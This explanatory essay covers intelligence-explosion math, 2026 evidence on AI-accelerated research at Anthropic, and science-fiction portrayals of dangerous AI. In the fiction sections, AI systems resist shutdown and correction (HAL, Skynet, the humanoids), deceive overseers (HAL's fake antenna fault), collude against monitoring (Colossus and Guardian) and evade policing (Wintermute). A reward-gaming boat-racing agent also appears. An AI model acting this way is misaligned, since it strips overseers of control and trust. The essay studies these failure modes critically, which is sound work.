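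With k = 1 and I = 1 at the start, the equation has a simple solution in each of three cases.

- If a = 0.5, then I = (1 + t/2)². Growth is polynomial, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If a = 1, then I = e^t. Growth is exponential, and each doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units.
- If a = 2, then I = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1.

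| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | no value |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

For any value of a above 1, the curve reaches infinity in a finite time, though that time may be long. If a = 1.1, it diverges at t = 10. At t = 1 it has reached only 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the plain exponential. No real measurement of intelligence could distinguish the two, so early data are a poor guide to whether an explosion is coming.

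In these terms, Chiang argues that a is below 1 for a single machine, while Good assumed it is at least 1. Vinge's zones would cap I whatever the value of a. Lem's barriers would stop growth at certain levels until some mind found a way across.

This equation is unsuitable for forecasting. It treats a and k as constants, though a would probably fall as the easy improvements ran out, and it leaves out chips, data and experiments. When it gives infinite intelligence, that is a sign that the model no longer applies.

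A deeper problem is that I has no agreed unit. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless all minds can be ranked along one line, and a system that is brilliant at algebra but hopeless at planning has no obvious place on it. Even with such a line, the shape of the curve depends on the scale. If we plot the logarithm of I, the exponential case becomes a straight line, but the a = 2 curve still goes to infinity at t = 1.

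### The evidence in 2026

Economists have tried to estimate the exponent for real AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) begin by tracking *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, rather than a single measure of intelligence. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent, with staff and computing power held fixed, progress speeds up by itself (a is above 1). If it raises the rate by less than 1 per cent, progress fizzles out (a is below 1). Cunningham and colleagues reply directly to Good that his explosion "may not follow" if returns diminish or something blocks the loop.

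Their rough calculation multiplies three numbers together and asks whether the result exceeds 1.

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. The return on effort is therefore about 1.
2. Capability responds to efficiency with a strength of about 6.5. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score.
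3. Nobody has measured the third number, the gain in research effort from one extra point on the index. For the product to exceed 1, it must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

They then estimated what the third number has been. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points above a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

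There was probably no self-sustaining acceleration over that period, but the 9 per cent is an average, and the nine economists believe the return is rising. Two of them work at METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. In a note for METR (2026), these two called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also explains why a burst of progress might stop. If training a model involves two necessary steps that each take half the computing power, eliminating the computing power needed for one only doubles the efficiency. Any further gains must come from the other step. The Decoder reports a similar effect at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck. AI might also get much better at tasks with checkable answers, including tuning algorithms, without getting much better at anything else.

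Newer evidence points to faster progress. Anthropic let a METR team examine its internal data for 11 weeks, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

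There are good reasons to be careful with this estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result depends on the method. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. If individuals were 12 times as fast and the company only twice as fast, most of the individual gain would not be carrying over to the company.

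Anthropic's own estimates rose during the year. In July, it wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in a later card for a smaller model.

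These numbers matter because Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, by which point it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company's August risk report put its models short of that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant as an early warning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions because the details would help other companies go faster too, according to a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

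People still direct the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the index would follow a steeper straight line, which is not yet an intelligence explosion. An exponent above 1 would make the line keep getting steeper without extra staff or chips, but one year of data from one company is not enough to establish that the exponent is above 1. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the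 11 weeks.

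## How do fictional machines become dangerous, and which safeguards do the stories test?

Fictional machines can do great harm without coming near any limit on intelligence, and several of those described here would not count as superintelligent. Čapek's robots, for example, won because they outnumbered people. The stories disagree about why machines become dangerous, and the cause determines which safeguards might work. A rule against hurting people won't stop a machine that believes it is protecting them, and an off switch won't help if the danger comes from an entire economy.

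### An instruction obeyed too literally

"With Folded Hands", a novelette by the American writer Jack Williamson, appeared in the July issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), the magazine that John W. Campbell later renamed *Analog*. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household robots in a small town. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming new building on a vacant lot, and inside it a small, graceful machine called a humanoid. A single brain on a distant planet controls all the humanoids, and it follows one Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." The takeover proceeds by steps that mostly look like favours:

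1. The humanoids offer every household a free trial and ask business owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. When Underhill refuses, one of them tells him he has "no choice, really".
2. By the next day a humanoid is serving at the drugstore, the trucking company has signed itself over, and the bank has stopped lending to Underhill.
3. Underhill drives through a red light, and the humanoid that pulls him over explains that driving is too dangerous for people. Every car will soon have a humanoid driver.
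4. The humanoids apply the same reasoning to everything else that might hurt somebody, until they are watching every human activity.
5. Unhappiness is also a harm, so they operate on the brains of people who resist, and the patients wake up content.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built machines that no human could misuse, which meant that nobody could correct them either. He and Underhill try to destroy the central brain from a distance and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, and Underhill rides home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

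The humanoids follow their directive as worded, but it contains three verbs and doesn't say which takes priority, and they put "guard" above "obey". Alignment researchers call this a specification problem: an instruction omits something its writers care about, and a capable system exploits the omission. Researchers take the problem very seriously, partly because small versions are easy to produce. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

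Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay that compares Williamson with Isaac Asimov, points out that the directive doesn't mention self-preservation. The humanoids protect themselves anyway, because they could not serve or guard anyone if they were destroyed. Williamson described a case of instrumental convergence decades before researchers named it. Sledge's precaution is the worse of his two mistakes, since people can survive a badly worded instruction if somebody can still change it.

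### Conflicting orders

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), by Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter and kills four of the five astronauts on board. The film barely explains why. Clarke's novel of the same year gives part of the answer, and his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), sets it out as a chain of events:

1. HAL's basic purpose is to process information accurately, without distorting or concealing any of it.
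2. Security officials order HAL to hide the real aim of the mission, the study of an alien object, from Bowman and Poole, the two astronauts who will be awake for the journey.
3. HAL cannot do both. It comes to see the people monitoring it from Earth as a threat, and it tries to break the radio link by reporting a fault in the antenna that does not exist.
4. Bowman and Poole find nothing wrong with the antenna and discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips.
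5. HAL decides to get rid of the crew. It can finish the mission alone, and with the crew dead it would have nobody left to deceive.

Two parts of this chain correspond to problems that alignment researchers study. A commercial chatbot takes instructions from the company that trained it, the business that runs it and the person typing, and its developers have to decide whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The officials responsible for HAL never made that decision. HAL also turns to murder only after it learns of a plan to switch it off, as instrumental convergence would predict of any machine with a mission to complete.

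HAL's nervous breakdown is harder to defend. Clarke gives HAL something like paranoia, but a contradictory instruction gives a program no particular reason to become paranoid. It might simply follow one order and ignore the other. Clarke's suggested remedy, telling the machine the truth, is sensible, though. In the 1984 film of the sequel, HAL's designer tells it that a manoeuvre will probably destroy it, and HAL thanks him and cooperates.

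### Rival systems that join forces

In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the American president gives a computer control of the country's nuclear missiles. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain so that neither enemies nor panicking politicians can tamper with it. Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a line to it. The two machines begin with elementary arithmetic and quickly reach mathematics that no human can follow. The two governments, worried about their secrets, cut the line. Both machines then fire missiles, and the governments restore it. From then on Colossus and Guardian act as one system. They defeat an attempt to disarm the missiles and order people to build them a more powerful successor. Colossus does keep the peace, as its makers asked, and tells Forbin that he will come to love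 it.

The two governments were rivals, but nobody had built that rivalry into the machines. Both machines had the job of preventing an attack, and each could do it far better with the other's help. This matters for a proposal people still make, to keep a powerful AI in check by having other AIs watch it or compete with it. The plan works only if the watchers' goals conflict with those of the watched system, so researchers who design such schemes treat collusion as one of the main ways the schemes could fail.

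The machine is given every missile, with no means of taking them back, because Forbin feared human interference more than he feared the machine. His reason is nearly the same as Sledge's, and it makes the handover less of a plot convenience than it seems.

### Hostility after awakening

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the war began when Skynet, a network that ran American defences, "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the more detailed account in *Terminator 2* (1991), the military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence. It learns faster and faster until it becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to shut it down. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

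Most people remember Skynet becoming conscious, which is the part of the story with the least support in research. According to the careful accounts that Eden surveyed, machines are likely to be indifferent to people, not hateful. The plot of *Terminator 2* works just as well if Skynet never becomes conscious, because it still has a reason, like HAL, to stop people from switching it off. The attempted shutdown corresponds to a real research concern, unlike hatred that arrives with consciousness. Researchers still argue over whether comparisons with *The Terminator* help or hinder them.

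### Economic competition

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the danger comes from economic competition, and no machine decides to kill humanity. The novel begins in the near future with Manfred Macx, who gives his inventions away and uses software to set up companies faster than any tax office can follow. These companies are little more than code, and they own and sue one another. Over the following decades, automated firms and heavily altered human minds develop what Stross calls Economics 2.0, which allocates resources so much better than ordinary markets that nobody can compete in it without replacing most of what makes them human.

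The winners then take apart the inner planets to build the extra computing power they need. The remaining people, who call their successors the Vile Offspring, retreat to floating cities on Saturn and eventually have to leave the solar system. Along the way, an expedition discovers that alien civilisations went through something similar. One of the aliens it meets is an intelligent financial scam that has outlived its makers.

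Some researchers now study this danger under the name gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that reason weakens as machines take over the work. People could own the machines and live off the profits, but only while the courts that protect ownership still answer to people, and a legal system that runs at the speed of Economics 2.0 would not. Stross is less convincing on the pace, since he fits the dismantling of planets into a few decades, though the mechanism would work just as well over two centuries.

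It is also the hardest of the five dangers to guard against, because each step is legal and makes somebody richer. Williamson's humanoids begin the same way, with a free trial and a better product.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers, and he gave his own robots built-in rules. He first set out the Three Laws of Robotics in full in "Runaround", a story of 1942:

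1. A robot must not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Troynovant notes that Williamson's slogan makes the same basic points as Asimov's laws, which is a problem for anyone who finds the laws reassuring. Asimov himself based most of his plots on the ways the laws go wrong.

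In "Runaround", Powell and Donovan, two engineers on Mercury, need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps the heat out of their base. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, and hours later they find it running in circles around the pool. Powell works out that the Second Law, which makes robots obey orders, is acting weakly because Donovan gave the order casually. The manufacturer has also strengthened Speedy's Third Law, which makes it protect itself, because the model is expensive. Gases near the pool could damage Speedy, so it circles as the order pulls it in and the danger pushes it away.

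Asimov gives no numbers, but a simple model shows how Speedy gets stuck. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength w, and the danger pushes it back with strength s/r, where r is the distance in kilometres from the centre of the pool and s is how much the robot values its own safety. The pull and push are equal at r = s/w. If the edge of the pool is one kilometre from the centre, Speedy reaches it only if s/w is less than 1.

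- An ordinary robot with a casual order (s = 1, w = 2) would balance at 0.5 kilometres, so it reaches the pool first.
- A strengthened robot with a firm order (s = 4, w = 8) would also balance at 0.5 kilometres and reaches the pool too.
- A strengthened robot with a casual order (s = 4, w = 2) balances at 2 kilometres and never arrives.

Neither change does any damage alone. The balance is also stable, because the danger has a stronger effect than the order if Speedy drifts inwards, and a weaker one if it drifts outwards. The engineers throw acid that gives off more of the harmful gas, hoping to drive Speedy home. In the model, raising the danger by half moves the circle out from 2 kilometres to 3, and in the story Speedy also backs away and starts circling again. Powell finally walks out into heat that would soon kill him. Because the First Law outweighs everything else, Speedy comes to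 carry him back.

Asimov's robots weigh the laws against each other, although the laws as worded form a strict ranking in which even the most casual order overrides self-preservation. Under that ranking, Speedy would have walked straight into the gas. Weighing the laws protects expensive machines from careless orders but makes a deadlock possible. In "Runaround", a man has to risk his life to make this safeguard work. The laws also depend on what the robot knows. Speedy does not know that two people will die without the selenium, so the First Law plays no part until Powell puts himself in danger in front of the robot.

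### Benevolent rule

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four great Machines run the world's economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. But small errors have appeared, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. She realises that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. With each error, someone in a movement that opposes the Machines loses a job or a little influence. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity, have concluded that humanity needs them, and are protecting themselves while doing as little harm as they can.

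Byerley finds this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. People no longer decide where they are going and cannot find out. Calvin suggests that the Machines won't explain themselves because the truth would hurt human pride, and they count that as harm. In this report's terms, Asimov's happy ending is a civilisational catastrophe. His Machines reason much as Williamson's humanoids do, but they are far gentler and let people go on believing that humans are in charge.

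Iain M. Banks made a better case for benevolent rule in his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, which have many admirers in the AI industry. The Culture is a galactic society without money or serious illness, where people can live for centuries and do largely as they please. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds, and they restrain one another mainly through reputation. In *Excession* (1996), one ship breaks a strong taboo by reading people's thoughts without permission, and the other ships shun it and give it an obscene nickname.

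Banks never fully explains why the Minds bother with people, but *Look to Windward* (2000) offers a hint. In the novel, AIs built to be perfect, with no trace of their makers' culture, leave the physical universe almost immediately. This suggests that the Minds stay because their makers gave them some of the Culture's own values. If so, the society depends on having solved the alignment problem long before the first book begins.

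The harm appears mostly in the Culture's dealings with other societies. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's espionage service wants a champion game player to help bring down a cruel empire. A drone blackmails him into going, and the reader learns only at the end that the drone was working for the service all along. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture's meddling in another society has set off a civil war that killed billions. At home, the citizens are free in almost every respect, but they depend on the Minds' continuing goodwill and could not take power back if the Minds lost it.

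### Prohibition and policing

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a religious war that destroyed every thinking machine. The name recalls Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* describes a people who also destroyed their inventions. A commandment now forbids anyone to make a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". Herbert says little about what the machines did. One character explains that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this let other people who owned machines enslave them. The robot war that many readers now associate with the Jihad comes mainly from later books by Kevin J. Anderson and Herbert's son Brian.

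Vinge argued that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machines first. Herbert avoids this problem by giving all of humanity one empire and a shared religious taboo, though the planet Ix still makes its living from technology that the taboo barely allows. Humanity escapes dependence on machines but ends up with other severe problems, including hereditary rulers, a secret breeding programme and a dangerous reliance on one scarce drug. Without computers, noble houses rely on Mentats, people trained from childhood to calculate. Starship navigators find safe routes by taking the drug, spice, which gives them glimpses of the future. Spice comes from a single desert planet, so whoever holds that planet can cut off the empire's interstellar travel.

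William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) depicts less drastic safeguards. Companies may own AIs, but an international force, the Turing police, watches for any that try to grow beyond their permitted limits. Each AI is also wired to a device that can destroy it. Wintermute, which belongs to a rich and secretive family, wants to merge with its twin, Neuromancer, but someone else has to speak a password that Wintermute cannot learn. So it recruits a human team, paying a hacker named Case and rebuilding a soldier's shattered mind so that he can lead them. The Turing police arrest Case before the job is done, but Wintermute kills the three officers with gardening robots and the merger succeeds.

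In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, every technical limit on the AI Wintermute works as its designers intended. The Turing police fail to contain it because people have their own reasons to help it. Case helps because his employer has put sacs of poison in his blood vessels. While the policing lasts, it keeps two minds from becoming what they want to be, and the officers die enforcing it. Gibson doesn't treat the merger of those minds as a catastrophe. The merged mind tells Case that things are much the same as before, and that it has found another of its kind in a distant star system.

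### What films and television leave out

One author's favourite examples can support almost any view of science fiction, which makes surveys useful. The interaction designer Christopher Noessel wanted to know which stories about AI the screen was failing to tell. *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on his website Sci-fi Interfaces, began with a workshop of eight people at a retreat in Norway and proceeded as follows:

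1. Noessel combined the workshop's list of films and television programmes with others from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb.
2. For each one, he asked what it implied that people should do about AI now. This gave him 35 "takeaways", and a single film could have several.
3. He read manifestos by groups concerned with the future of AI and reduced them to a list of recommendations.
4. He matched the takeaways to the recommendations and looked at what was left over on each side.

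*Untold AI* counted 120 titles, from *Metropolis* (1927) to 2018, and 103 of them were at least partly American. Noessel also rated each title's attitude to AI from −2 to 2, and the average was slightly negative. He found far fewer superintelligences than machines of roughly human ability. He attributed this to plot, because a machine that can outthink the heroes at every step leaves them nothing to do. That is why Skynet is not very clever and Colossus is too new to have lost all its weaknesses.

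The commonest takeaway was that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the idea that evil people will use AI for evil. The ranking in *Untold AI* also shows how rarely the screen tells most of the stories described above:

| Danger | Closest takeaway | Rank out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility after awakening | AI will be evil | 7 |
| Hostility after awakening | AI will suddenly develop sentience or emotions | 10 |
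| Rival systems that join forces | Several AIs will balance each other (the opposite) | 24 |
| An instruction obeyed too literally | AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26 |
| Economic competition | AI will influence people through money | 31 |

Conflicting orders have no takeaway of their own. The danger with the weakest support in research is the one that appears most often.

In the first version of the comparison, 22 of the manifestos' recommendations appeared somewhere on screen and 27 did not. The number missing rose to 29 when Noessel added two more manifestos. The missing recommendations include keeping AI secure from criminals, making it explain its decisions, deciding who is legally liable for it and managing its effect on jobs. In *Untold AI video* and the posts collected with it, Noessel attributes these gaps partly to the difficulty of filming careful design, which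 takes a long time and looks repetitive, so films reduce it to a montage. Twelve of the stories' takeaways matched no recommendation, and he called them "pure fiction". They include machines that are simply evil, machines that long to be human, and machines that come to value life because people are so lovable.

Noessel then scored the titles, giving each one point for every takeaway that matched a recommendation and subtracting five for every myth. He multiplied each total by the title's critics' rating on Rotten Tomatoes. The television series *Person of Interest* won, ahead of *Alien*, the film of *Colossus* and *2001*. *The Terminator* came eighth, even though Noessel also names its series as the main one that still portrays AI as inherently evil. He gave the film credit for showing that people would have been safer with a working off switch.

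Noessel did all the tagging himself and calls it "much more of a craft than a science". Long franchises count several times, and his sources favour films in English. The manifestos also reflect what worried people in 2018. He classed the legal rights of AI as pure fiction because he thought human-level machines were a long way off. Still, another judge would have to disagree with him a great deal to move surprising interpretations from 26th place to first.

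### Scoring the decisions of fictional machines

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, did almost exactly that. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind and Princeton, let a language model do most of the work:

1. The model listed 824 works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical choice. They include films, programmes, novels and 95 scientific books.
2. From memory, without the original texts, it described the key moments in each work, what the machine did, and better or worse things it could have done. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.
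3. Three people judged 264 of the answers, which belonged to 51 questions. They agreed completely on 189.
4. The researchers compared those 189 judgements with what the fictional machines did and with the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model.

The fictional machines did what the judges wanted 21.2 per cent of the time. Gemini agreed with the judges on 79.4 per cent of the answers, and on up to 95.8 per cent when it checked the answers against a written set of rules, which the researchers call a constitution. The researchers also repeated the test after instructing Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good.

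| Rules given to Gemini | Normal test | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, with one round of automatic amendments | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Asimov's laws, a plot device from 1942, did rather well. Amending them improved the normal score but ruined their resistance to the swap. The 128 rules held up best, but they run to more than 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain from having any rules may come from the wording of the test. With rules, Gemini had to determine whether an answer broke them, which is easier than determining whether it was desirable.

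The 21.2 per cent figure should be read more cautiously than the headline comparison suggests, because the judged questions came from only six of the 824 works: *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and *Superintelligence*, a non-fiction book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. At least three of the six are famous because their machines kill people. The comparison is also uneven, because the fictional machines had to act, whereas Gemini only had to recognise good and bad answers on a list. And the model's memory is unreliable. In its question about Skynet, the network attacks to save the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. The researchers point out this error and argue that an invented dilemma is just as useful for testing.

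In a much larger sample of 13,058 moments from 783 works, a language model labelled the reasons for bad decisions. Misinterpreting instructions was the most common, at 14.8 per cent, followed by sacrificing some people for a supposed greater good (14.6) and conflicting goals (11.9). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent. Noessel put surprising interpretations near the bottom, but the two surveys measured different things. Noessel asked what lesson an audience would take from a whole film, while the model explained single decisions, in books as well as on screen. HAL's murders might count as a misread order in one survey and as a machine violently defending itself in the other. A language model may also default to "misinterpretation" when it lacks details of the plot.

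Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine that turns the whole world, people included, into paperclips. Gemini rejected that plan. From these results, Sermanet and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that a machine with broad abilities would also have the common sense to know what people meant, which would make the paperclip disaster unlikely.

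But the thesis is about a machine's goals, and the researchers tested only its understanding. A machine that recognises the answer people prefer may not act on it, and the researchers list deception and hidden goals among the dangers they did not test. The humanoids understand Underhill when he tells them that he wants to run his own business and look after his own family, but they do not let him.

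## What happens in stories where a civilisation's tools outrun its understanding?

Sledge, who invented the humanoids, knew exactly how they worked, but that knowledge didn't help him. Other writers start with a civilisation that depends on tools nobody understands. Many of these tools have no goals. They wear out, or somebody uses them for a job they don't suit, or they do something their owners never suspected.

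### Forgetting how the machine works

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation. Vashti, who lectures to distant audiences through it, thinks this is a very good life, but her son Kuno disagrees. The people who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full directions, and their successors each mastered a part, but the better anyone knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

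The collapse takes years. The Central Committee abolishes respirators, so nobody can visit the surface, and lecturers decide that a talk on the sea is just as good when the speaker compiles it from earlier talks. Then the music develops an odd sighing noise. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, threatens to take the matter to the Central Committee, and learns that complaints about the Mending Committee must go through the Mending Committee. After a while people get used to the sighing, and then to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. One day beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and people can't get used to that. The Mending Committee confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and a famous lecturer urges everyone to be patient with it. Some time later all communication fails without warning, and then the air and light fail too.

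Divided knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because no single person understands how a modern city works either. Forster's people have also thrown away their only backup, and they treat each new fault as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later described the same habit of treating faults as normal at NASA, where engineers grew used to damaged seals on the space shuttle's boosters before *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson argues that the Machine's people are destroyed because the niche they have adapted to is narrow, unreliable and impossible for them to leave, not because of adaptation as such. In *When the Machine Stops*, March-Russel finds that the story's people are growing less able to picture any other way of living. Vashti fits that well, since the phrase means nothing to her when Kuno warns her that the Machine is stopping.

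A few exiles survive on the surface, so Forster's catastrophe is civilisational and not existential.

### Technology as ritual

In *Foundation* (1951), which Isaac Asimov assembled from magazine stories that began in 1942, a galactic empire is slowly losing its technical knowledge. Its chancellor, Lord Dorwin, is proud of his archaeology, which consists of reading what dead archaeologists wrote and deciding which of them was right. Like Forster's lecturers, he relies on second-hand accounts. When bad repairs cause a nuclear power station to explode and kill millions, his government plans to restrict nuclear power rather than train more technicians.

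On Terminus, a planet at the edge of the empire, a colony of scientists still understands reactors, which its four neighbours no longer do. The mayor of Terminus, Salvor Hardin, gives them nuclear power as part of a religion. Its priests learn to work the controls and are taught about the Galactic Spirit, but they learn none of the physics, and they believe everything they are taught. When one of the kingdoms attacks Terminus, its priests stop work and the kingdom goes dark. The priest aboard the attacking flagship pronounces a curse, and a hidden device cuts the ship's power.

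Operating a machine by rote, as most people drive cars, works as long as somebody who knows the theory can come and help. The empire is running out of such people. Late in the book, a trader meets its technicians, a hereditary caste who would be helpless if a single tube burned out. Hardin's priests can still call on Terminus, and he wants them to depend on it. Everyone in Forster's world is ignorant, whereas Hardin keeps other people ignorant because it gives a small, weak planet power over large, armed ones. It is hard to believe, though, that no priest in any of the kingdoms ever works out some physics for himself.

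### Knowledge recovered without wisdom

Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) begins about six centuries after a nuclear war. The survivors blamed scientists for it, burned books and killed nearly everyone with an education. An engineer named Leibowitz founded an order of monks to hide what was left, and the monks are still copying texts they can't understand.

In Walter M. Miller Jr.'s *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, set centuries after a nuclear war, a novice monk named Brother Francis finds a "Fallout Survival Shelter" with room for fifteen. He is alarmed because he thinks a Fallout is a kind of demon. Inside is a circuit diagram that belonged to Leibowitz, the engineer who founded his order. Francis spends fifteen years making an illuminated copy without ever learning what the circuit was for.

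Six centuries later, a monk has built an electric lamp, which novices power by walking a treadmill. Thon Taddeo, the leading scholar of his day, comes to study the old papers while his cousin, a king, conquers the neighbouring states. The officers who escort Taddeo spend the visit sketching the abbey's walls to judge how well it would serve as a fort. Taddeo regrets this but will not oppose the ruler who pays for his work. After six more centuries, people again have spacecraft and nuclear weapons, and fight another nuclear war. A group of monks leaves for the stars with the books.

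The rulers who start the second war know the history of the first, and some of their subjects still carry genetic damage from it. They are in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a technological adolescence, with adult powers but no adult restraint. The monks didn't cause the war by preserving the books, because Taddeo was already close to a theory of electricity on his own, and the old papers mostly saved him time. Miller makes the cycle feel inevitable by showing only three moments in eighteen hundred years and leaving out whatever people tried in between to prevent it.

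### Tools that nobody on Earth made

In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, aliens land at several places on Earth, stay two days and leave without taking any notice of people. The areas they visited, called Zones, are full of strange objects and invisible traps. Scientists study the objects, and smugglers called stalkers steal them. A physicist in the novel suggests that the visitors stopped for a picnic and the objects are their litter, in which case people are like the ants and birds that come out afterwards to inspect the wrappers.

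Some of the litter is useful. Small black rods supply apparently endless power and multiply by dividing, so people run cars on them. The physicist suspects this is like hammering nails with a microscope. Others are dreadful, such as a jelly that turns bones to rubber. Redrick Schuhart, a stalker on his way to prison, distrusts the buyers but sells them some because his wife and daughter will need the money.

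In *Roadside Picnic*, the knowledge needed to understand the Zone's alien objects was never on Earth, but people can experiment. Redrick crosses the Zone by throwing metal nuts ahead of him and watching how they fall. Trial and error is sound when a mistake loses only a nut, but it would be a bad way to investigate the jelly, where a mistake could kill people.

The philosopher John Gray's *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (2026) uses the novel *Roadside Picnic* to describe AI systems that are passing beyond human understanding and control. The comparison is only partly fair. Engineers can copy a model, run it a million times and inspect every number inside it, and they have records of how they made it. Redrick, the novel's protagonist, has no comparable access to the alien objects he scavenges. But engineers are still far from being able to predict a model's behaviour from the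 numbers inside it.

### Five thousand years of old software

The traders in Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, the Qeng Ho, made their own tools, or at least their ancestors did. akkartik.name's *Software archeology in a mature programming environment* (2014) reproduces a scene in which young Pham Nuwen, who grew up in a castle, learns to program aboard one of their ships. Some of the ship's software is five thousand years old and still running. The traders think that their clocks count seconds from the first Moon landing. The count really begins about fifteen million seconds later, at the zero point of one of the first operating systems. (This is evidently Unix, which counts from the start of 1970. The true gap is nearer 14.2 million.)

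In Vernor Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, the most common accidents in space happen when somebody uses an ancient program for a purpose it never suited. Pham proposes rewriting everything, but his shipmates object that this would take a thousand programmers about a century and that the programmers would introduce inconsistencies of their own. They add that the new system still wouldn't fit all the applications that people occasionally need.

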